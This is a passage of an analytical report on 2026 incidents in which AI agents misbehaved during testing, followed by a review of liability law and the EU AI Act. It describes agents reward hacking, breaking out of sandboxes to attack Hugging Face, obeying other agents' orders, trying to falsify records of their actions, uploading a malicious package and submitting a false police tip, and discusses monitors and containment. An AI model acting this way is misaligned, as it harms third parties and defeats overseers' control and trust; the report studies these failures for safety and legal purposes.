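Training partly explains the agents' behavior. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that its "updated" time showed a particular value. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine, changed the value and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software. It broke into the place where the original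 was stored, copied it and was rewarded for a perfect match.

These are ordinary cases of reward hacking, but the models learned something more general from them than a trick for one test. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model. The frequency of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI suspects that models applied what they had learned from legitimate teamwork when they were supposed to work alone.

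The early July repair erased the messages but did not undo the model's training. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the new board came from a model that had trained while the old board was in use. They found a different method within about a day of the restart. An engineer who thought of the board as a fault in Artifactory would have overestimated how safe the rebuilt service was.

METR's transcripts strongly suggest that the agents understood their limits. Their instructions limited them to the intended weakness. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some others left or refused. In one exchange, an agent asked about emailing the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed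 the idea as social engineering, even though agents on the board were hacking the site that hosted such data.

The agents also took orders from one another. One hesitated because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, except that no outsider had planted the text. METR searched the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was happening, but none in which one did.

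Some agents even accepted the likely failure of their own tasks to help the group. Coordinators recruited agents for experiments that could crash them, choosing ones that were running out of time. One recruit wrote that it should "obey collective". Many volunteers believed that they had already ruined their chances, so they had little to lose, but others had a large budget left. A safety plan based only on each agent's incentive to raise its own score would have missed this behavior.

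METR also found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale tests of doing so. The agents were trying to mislead an imagined automated scorer, and neither METR nor OpenAI found much evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

METR acknowledges several limits to that evidence. OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation, agreed its questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. The counts of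 agents and messages are more reliable than the classifications of the agents' goals.

### Is this an ordinary problem?

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Critics think this makes the problem sound too ordinary. They argue that developers will always set some broken tasks by accident, and that they train for persistence because it makes models useful. A stuck and persistent agent then has a reason to look for help, so in their view the messages weren't a separate coincidence. The critics also doubt that patching reward hacks one at a time will give OpenAI a model that doesn't look for them.

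The critics are right about the confluence. The first two rare events helped to cause the third, so the three were more likely to occur together than if they had been independent. The critics' doubts about patching are harder to assess, because OpenAI's remedies go further than its diagnosis. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaching them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. It also plans to check the alignment of models it never intends to release. The critics accept that these steps are useful but expect them to fail as models become more capable, and this incident can't show whether they will.

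One of OpenAI's findings complicates both readings. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) from OpenAI's commercial products. In separate tests, an automatic reviewer available in these products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

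The same model can behave very differently when the ordinary software and text around it change. This supports the engineers' case for building safety outside the model. But a prompt works by influencing which actions the model selects, so a purely physical idea of containment doesn't explain the result.

The experiments are preliminary, and although the rate can fall "more than 100-fold", it does not always fall that far. As a rough illustration, a 100-fold drop would have left seven attackers instead of 700. Seven would have been far less dangerous without hundreds of others to help them, but it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face credentials.

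### What OpenAI could have done on 27 June

On either reading, OpenAI needed to stop the run. The readings differ on what should have happened next and what OpenAI needed to know before restarting.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Advice from the security reading | Advice from the agent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the run continue | Stop the run, cut Artifactory's link to the internet and look for signs of a takeover | Also pause training of the same model, and read what its agents were trying to achieve |
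| 7 July | Restarted the tests with a rebuilt service | Restart only when agents have no shared place to write and no route out | Also remove the broken tasks and check whether the model still looks for a way out when it is stuck |

A search of Artifactory on 27 June would have revealed the administrator access that agents had gained the evening before. It might also have led someone to read the messages, in which agents asked for answers to tasks they couldn't solve. That reader could then have asked how many of those tasks had a solution.

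The staff on duty had correctly identified what was scanning the network and how. OpenAI hasn't explained in detail why the staff thought the scanning could continue. A likely reason is that the alert came from a hacking test. A scan by an office printer would have suggested an intruder, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe for weaknesses. To recognise the problem, staff had to ask whether the agents' task required what they were doing. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

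A framework that treats agents as ordinary software did worst here. Its monitoring caught the failure, in the sense that somebody noticed it, but the alert didn't lead anyone to the cause because the procedure didn't list unauthorized cooperation between agents as a reason to stop.

OpenAI has since changed the procedure. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure therefore have to pause the run, which they did not have to do in June. The new rule would have helped whichever reading is correct, provided that the monitor classed the alert as that severe.

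Complete isolation would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have stopped training from rewarding agents that broke out of narrower limits. Those agents would still have had that tendency in the next test, so OpenAI would have depended on every later sandbox isolating them as well as the first.

### Anthropic's test incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so these agents didn't need an unknown flaw to get online.

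The security reading seems to fit Anthropic's case even better, since someone had left access open. The agents had been asked to hack, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

But their instructions don't explain everything they did. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the most serious example, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install software. A misconfigured network made that possible, but a person seeing the same evidence might have stopped to ask whether the targets were real.

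Containment mattered even less in a fourth incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Fortune reports that agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. With no barrier to internet access, the testers were relying on the agents to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

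### A false tip to the police

The incident closest to everyday office work involved no hacking. On 9 October Anthropic published a post called "Investigating unintended model actions". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone in the area who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

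Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic explained that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A false witness statement could count as destructive, but the model had to infer that.

Claude submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip had done little damage, because an ordinary spam filter at the police end had caught the mistake that Anthropic missed, and nobody passed the tip on for investigation.

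The agent misled the police by using a permission it had on a page it was allowed to visit. The sandbox didn't fail, and the agent didn't steal a credential. Least privilege could still have helped. Anthropic could have blocked the browser from submitting anything, or run the exercise on saved copies of web pages. But an agent that can't submit forms can't practise booking a table or renewing a library card, which is presumably what such an exercise is for.

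A longer list of forbidden acts would help a little. It could ban form submissions but might still miss chat windows or telephone links. A list of permitted acts is safer, because anything its author forgot stays forbidden. A company can write such a list for processing invoices much more easily than Anthropic could for browsing random web pages.

Anthropic's post also describes Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. The company has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This containment measure is sensible, but by adopting it Anthropic also concedes that it can't yet rely on the models to behave well online.

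### From laboratories to products

All these incidents happened in tests or training runs, under conditions that made misconduct more likely than it would be in a product. The developers had switched off safeguards, and many of the tasks involved hacking. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy, and ran tens of thousands of agents at once. The OpenAI model most responsible was not available to customers. The count of 700 attackers is therefore very weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will break into a supplier's computer.

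The incidents are evidence of what can happen when certain conditions come together, but they can't show how often it happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. So many cases make a single freak accident an unlikely explanation.

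Some of the models are also available to customers. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, though it ran with reduced safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so the false tip didn't depend on exceptional hacking ability. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was running in its commercial harness when it hit an access error and used a stray token.

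The agents were taking a test, but that made no difference to Hugging Face. The intrusion happened before anyone had decided whether the models were fit for release, and the main model was never going to be released. Checks that begin when a product goes on sale would never have applied to the main model and would have come too late for the other.

A company with an invoice agent can at least avoid recreating the conditions of these incidents. Suppose three of the forty invoices refer to deleted orders, so the agent can't match them. If its instructions say only that the queue must be empty by Friday, it has the same kind of task as the agent that needed a file it couldn't open. The bookkeeper could let it return an invoice marked "can't match" and count that as finished work. The company could also give each agent its own credential and keep one agent's notes out of the folder where the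 next looks for instructions.

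## Whether existing liability law reaches harm done by agents

Suppose the company skips those precautions, and its invoice agent uses a password it found to get into a supplier's server. The supplier will want somebody to pay for the repairs, but nobody at the company asked for the break-in, and perhaps nobody expected it. Lawyers can argue that someone is liable because they intended the harm or should have foreseen it, because a product was defective, or because someone else acted on their behalf. When an agent causes the harm, these arguments can lead to very different answers about liability.

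### Intent in American hacking law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that hacking laws fit agents badly. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, they "would read like a criminal indictment", according to Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes that Ohm doesn't regard agents as independent of the companies that make them. The problem Ohm sees is that the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, and no person at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's computers.

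Ohm's substitution works less well for Anthropic. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that in some of Anthropic's tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation. A human tester who believed that wouldn't have intended to break into a real company either.

Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, but OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents until days after the intrusion. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he wouldn't rely on a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also thinks Congress may need to act.

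Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more hopeful about the existing statute. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a provision that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could be reckless. That does seem reckless, but recklessness in this provision concerns only the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

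Their precedents have the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many machines. He hadn't meant to do damage, but he had designed the program to enter computers he had no right to use. More recently, a court accepted that a car owner had adequately alleged intent against Porsche's American company after a remote software update, which Porsche had deliberately sent to the car, caused unintended damage. OpenAI deliberately set its agents on test machines but didn't send them to Hugging Face.

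Repeated incidents could strengthen the case. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. If a developer knows that one run in a thousand breaks into somebody's computer and starts 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one break-in is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

American law sometimes treats a result as intended if the person who acted knew it was substantially certain to follow. But lawyers usually resist applying this rule when the certainty comes only from statistics about a large activity. A railway company can be almost certain that someone will die on its tracks over the next twenty years, but we don't say it intends the death. Kajunju's argument is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of intent.

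In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues say companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". The order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but it can't remove an element that Congress wrote into the offence.

### Whose access it is

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court considered the user to be the one who had accessed Amazon, with the tool's help, so it thought Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim.

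FTC Chair Ferguson describes agents as tools so that companies can't escape responsibility. Here the same description helped a company, because responsibility can fall on a tool's user, who may be someone other than the company.

The result depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity, which sent back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. A company whose servers did so, or that controlled its agent more closely, might itself count as accessing the site. The court also left open claims in tort and contract.

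In the Hugging Face case, the user is easy to identify because OpenAI ran the agents for its own purposes. But OpenAI hadn't asked for anything from Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide whether access is intentional when a tool goes somewhere its user never sent it, because Perplexity's users had asked for something from Amazon.

A lawsuit filed in California on 29 September may test that. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, alleges that the intrusion broke the state's own computer-access law, which also covers a person who causes access. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The state law still requires knowledge, so the group faces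 much of the same difficulty. However, if it won the order, a later breach would be easier to prove, because civil contempt of court doesn't generally depend on intent.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and worry that laws based on intention could therefore exempt harm done with AI. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people who design, maintain and use it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

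Suppose the invoice agent delays a payment by telling a supplier that the company's bank has failed. Fraud normally requires someone to have known the statement was false, but the bookkeeper never saw it. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court would presume that the agent meant the supplier to believe the message, then ask whether the company and the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent such messages. The supplier wouldn't have to prove what a language model "knew", which Kolt doubts anyone can yet establish.

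They justify this by asking why the law considers people's mental states at all. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats understood that the statements were threatening, partly because people who fear a mistaken conviction will censor themselves. A program has no freedom of speech to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

That argument is persuasive for deciding who pays damages. It is much less persuasive when someone could go to prison, because the engineers who run an agent have liberty to protect. If the CFAA required only a lack of reasonable care instead of intent, an engineer could commit a crime by misconfiguring a network. Ayres and Balkin apply their method in detail to defamation and copyright, which are mostly civil matters, where it works best.

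In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the agent a legal person. They rely on experiments in which agents persist with goals and form strategies. Their approach takes more account of how agents behave, but a court would have to hear experts argue over an agent's goals, which Rajcic and Søgaard doubt anyone can measure objectively. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would save a supplier the expense of that dispute.

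Ohm wants Congress to let people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The CFAA already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so the change would achieve little unless it also changed the intent requirement. Ohm also proposes strict liability, which means paying without proof of fault, for agents that cause serious injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That probably wouldn't cover Ohm's leading example, the Hugging Face intrusion, because it injured nobody. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for agents' hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

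### What a programmer knew

Courts have already considered how legal tests of knowledge apply to machines. In April 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut off its supply of market prices. A trading program owned by another firm, B2C2, then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set an extreme fallback price in case the exchange ran short of normal orders. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

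In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that its trades with B2C2 were a mistake, which could cancel the contracts only if B2C2 had known about it. Because two programs had made the deal with no person watching, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same result, so the judges could treat its actions as choices the programmer had made in advance. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* summarises the reasoning that such an algorithm works within limits set by the programmer and generally does only what the programmer told it to do. The programmer hadn't set the price to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won.

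The method fails for the invoice agent because no programmer chose its actions in advance. Suppose the agent orders 4,000 chairs instead of 40, and the seller's agent accepts. The engineers who trained the seller's model have never heard of either company, and the seller's sales manager may have written one sentence of instructions. None of them knows about the mistake, even though the seller's agent may have had the buyer's floor plan, with room for 40 chairs, in its context.

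One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and asked instead whether a reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. That test works just as well for a language model as for a fixed program, and it is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. Mance's dissent in *Quoine* may therefore be more useful for agents than the majority opinion.

### Harm of a kind nobody predicted

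Negligence doesn't require intent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to meet it. Ohm told Liu that people harmed by agents could seek compensation under state negligence and product liability law, but expects "a lot of confusing case law" first.

Foreseeability matters at several of these stages. Courts usually require that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In a British case from 1963, workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. He won because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a claim need not fail because an agent caused a familiar kind of harm in an unusual way. A company that leaves a token with full access in a file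 can foresee the loss of its data, whether a thief, an employee or an agent finds the token.

The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. By the summer of 2026, it was clearly foreseeable that an agent might use more access than its task needs, but probably not that one might invent a witness statement while practising on random web pages. Each side will argue for the description that helps its case.

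Courts also weigh the cost of precautions. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that it is careless to omit a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose it costs $100 of an engineer's time to limit a token, and losing the database would cost $500,000. If the agent finds such a token only by blundering into it, with a chance of 0.01% a year, the expected loss is $50, and a reasonable company might leave the token alone. If the agent searches for tokens and is forty times as likely to find one, the expected loss is $2,000, and leaving the token alone is careless.

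The same omission can therefore be reasonable or negligent, depending on how the agent tends to behave. If the developer knew of this tendency from its tests but the customer did not, a court can ask whether the customer should have known and whether the developer should have warned the customer.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, proposes relaxing the foreseeability test for autonomous agents. It argues that opacity is not simply a fact about advanced AI, because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, and that they shouldn't benefit from the resulting unpredictability. It considers reform most urgent at the duty stage, where a judge can dismiss a case before a jury hears it. Courts would set clear categories in which a duty exists, instead of hearing detailed arguments about whether the developer could have foreseen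 the particular event. They would still examine foreseeability in detail when deciding breach and causation, so that developers wouldn't be liable for every harm.

The proposal is sensible, but its claim about choice goes too far. Nobody can yet build a fully predictable system with the same abilities, so developers can't choose predictability without giving up some of those abilities. They do choose whether to release an unpredictable system and what access to give it, which is enough to support a duty. However, the article limits its framework to personal injury, so a company that loses its database would still face the ordinary test.

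### Defects under the new EU directive

Under the EU's product liability directive (2024/2853), a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

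A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A European court could therefore call an agent that hacks its reward defective even if it met its specification.

Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A court could apply this to an agent that changes because of what it reads, since the wording isn't limited to changes in a model's weights. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product, but not when it comes from software still under their control. This exception fits agents well, because the developer often runs the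 model on its own servers.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A claimant would otherwise have to explain why a model took a particular action, which even its developer may be unable to do.

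A manufacturer must disclose only the evidence at its disposal. If nobody kept the emails an agent read before it acted, the manufacturer can say it has nothing to hand over. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. After two years of published experiments and incidents, few developers could convincingly make that argument about agents that misuse credentials.

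The directive's largest gap for agents is in the kinds of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes data, a family can claim against the manufacturer for lost photographs, but a car rental firm can't claim for lost bookings.

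Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. Governments often miss such deadlines. Because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, claimants in a country that is late must rely on the old national law. Courts should read that law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

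### Acting for the company

When an agent makes a promise or signs a contract, the usual dispute is whether it binds the company. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

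The reasoning in *Moffatt* also applies to agents. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that a passenger had no reason to trust one part of it less than another. It didn't need to determine why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. However, *Moffatt* is a small case from a tribunal that doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot wasn't an agent in this report's sense.

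American contract law settled a similar question in 1999 with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. If the invoice agent accepts a supplier's 5% late fee, the bookkeeper can't cancel the deal just because nobody at the company read it. In their notes, the drafters anticipated programs that might learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

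These rules protect people who deal with a company's agent, but they expose the company to whatever the agent agrees to. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, suggest two limits for EU contract law. The first is a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their risk. The invoice agent, for example, might pay known suppliers freely, need approval to accept a new one, and never take out a loan. The second is a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

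A company may still be bound when its agent ignores a red light, because a supplier can't see another company's internal limits and agency law often protects an outsider who reasonably believed that an agent had authority. The list solves this problem because it would be in a statute, which everyone can read. If loans were on the list, a bank that accepted a loan agreement signed by an agent would have no excuse. The list would have to stay short, because businesses could no longer automate anything on it.

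### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the defense that Air Canada tried. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 is meant to treat harm done through AI like other harm, which is one of the aims Koops found behind the phrase "technology-neutral". Easterbrook's followers might still call it a law of the horse because it names AI, but it creates no licence, test or new duty. If the invoice agent sends a customer's file to the wrong supplier, the law only prevents the company from using a defence that it wouldn't have had if it had sent the file itself.

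AB 316 may be slightly stricter on agents than existing law is on staff. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm done by an employee who was pursuing private business, and AB 316 arguably rules out the closest equivalent defense for an AI agent. On balance, the statute supports neutrality as a goal. It is only weak evidence that courts needed a special law to reach that goal, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* and the Dutch data protection regulator both rejected similar excuses without one.

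AB 316 also does less than its summary suggests. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others are responsible for part of the harm. A company that can't argue "the agent did it by itself" can therefore argue "nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this", which relies on much the same facts. Claimants must also still prove every element of their claim, including intent if a statute requires it.

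### Three harms compared

The table applies these doctrines to three incidents from 2026, as if the EU directive had already applied to the products involved.

| Route | PocketOS's customer database deleted | Hugging Face's servers entered | False tip sent to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that require intent | Gap, since nobody meant to delete it | Gap, since nobody at OpenAI chose the target | Gap, since nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the agent sent it |
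| Negligence | Fault is provable, but the type of loss is a problem | A strong case on fault, especially after the alert of 27 June | Fault is arguable, with almost no loss |
| EU product liability | No claim for business data | No claim for a company | No claim without injury or damage |
| Attribution | Clear for PocketOS, disputed among its suppliers | Clear, because OpenAI ran the agents | Clear, because Anthropic ran the agent |
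| Probable result | Customers can recover from PocketOS, which may not recover from anyone | Hugging Face recovers at least some of its costs | Nobody has a claim worth bringing |

The EU directive has the rules best suited to software that learns, but it would compensate none of these victims. Ohm's proposal for strict liability and the article on foreseeability also focus on physical injury, so they would do little for these victims. Personal injury is a reasonable priority, but agents currently work mostly with files, accounts and servers.

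After the deletion at PocketOS, the car rental firms would have had the easiest claims. They paid PocketOS to keep their bookings, and a company that breaks a contract usually can't defend itself by saying that it was careful. PocketOS would then have had to seek compensation from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Standard software terms usually cap what a supplier pays, often at a few months' fees. American courts are also reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. PocketOS had left the token in a file, which would further reduce any award. The loss could therefore stay with a small company that had no part in training the model, leaving the developer with little financial reason to find out why its agent searched for a token.

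Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered a break-in, so liability caps are less of an obstacle. Hugging Face could cite the decision to continue the run after the 27 June alert as evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on somebody. It would not need to prove that anyone expected this particular attack. OpenAI would probably reply that the losses were only financial and that Hugging Face had left working credentials in a public dataset. Hugging Face could answer that servers under an intruder's control are damaged until someone rebuilds them. A court might divide the losses between the two companies, but a settlement is more likely than a judgment.

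Existing liability law has its widest gap in the case of the false tip. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. The agent's message closely fits that description, but the offence requires knowledge, and no one at Anthropic had it. The police would have difficulty suing over a message that a spam filter caught, and American courts often refuse to let governments recover the cost of ordinary police work.

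If the police had arrested someone because of the tip, that person would have suffered a real loss. Many states protect people who report crimes from defamation suits unless they acted in bad faith. In those states, the person would have to prove that Anthropic acted in bad faith, even though it hadn't known about the report. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a jury could instead decide whether Anthropic had taken reasonable care over what its agent could submit.

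## How rules that name AI or agents have dealt with these failures

A jury can consider whether Anthropic took reasonable care only after somebody has suffered a loss and sued. Legislators write rules that name AI partly so that companies will look for failures earlier. The EU's AI Act is the most developed example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before companies used agents widely, and it entered into force in August 2024.

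The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", possible adaptiveness after release, and "explicit or implicit objectives". It therefore includes all three traits that older software rules leave out. But most of the Act's duties depend instead on the use a company intends for the system.

### Intended purpose

Most duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as employment, education or the administration of justice. Neither paying suppliers nor repairing software is on the list, so the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would probably not have been high-risk, however much access it had. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, from the industry group AAIF, gives an example of how the classification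 can change. Few duties may apply to an agent that summarises internal documents, but it may become high-risk if a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

Many agents have no single purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 that partly address this. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other materials suggest that such uses are feasible.

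Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that a fixed purpose can't describe an agent's risks because its intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable. This is too strong, because a developer who can't predict which file an agent will open can still test how often it looks for other people's credentials. Gardhouse and colleagues object, more convincingly, that an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which may have little to do with its stated purpose.

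The high-risk duties don't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The European Commission takes the position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's existing definitions cover agents without a separate category, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Act's ban on certain harmful manipulation and deception already applies to agents, as does its requirement for transparency when AI systems interact with people. If the invoice agent told a supplier about an invented bank failure, the transparency rule might require it to reveal that software had written the message, but the supplier could still believe the message.

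### Who is responsible after a change

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and supply it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, who use it. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess it before release. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider can set out some changes in advance, as with the FDA's change control plans.

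In-context learning fits this scheme badly. Suppose a hiring agent reads hundreds of messages from impatient managers and starts to skip reference checks. If reading a message can count as a substantial modification, the company might need a new assessment every week, but if it can't, nobody has to review the change.

The Act's definition makes a company the provider of a system that it builds and uses under its own name. This includes a company that takes an open model, adds a harness and gives it access to a live database, although Osmond and Jego say the division between providers and deployers collapses in that case. It is harder to ensure that the company knows enough about the model to do a provider's job.

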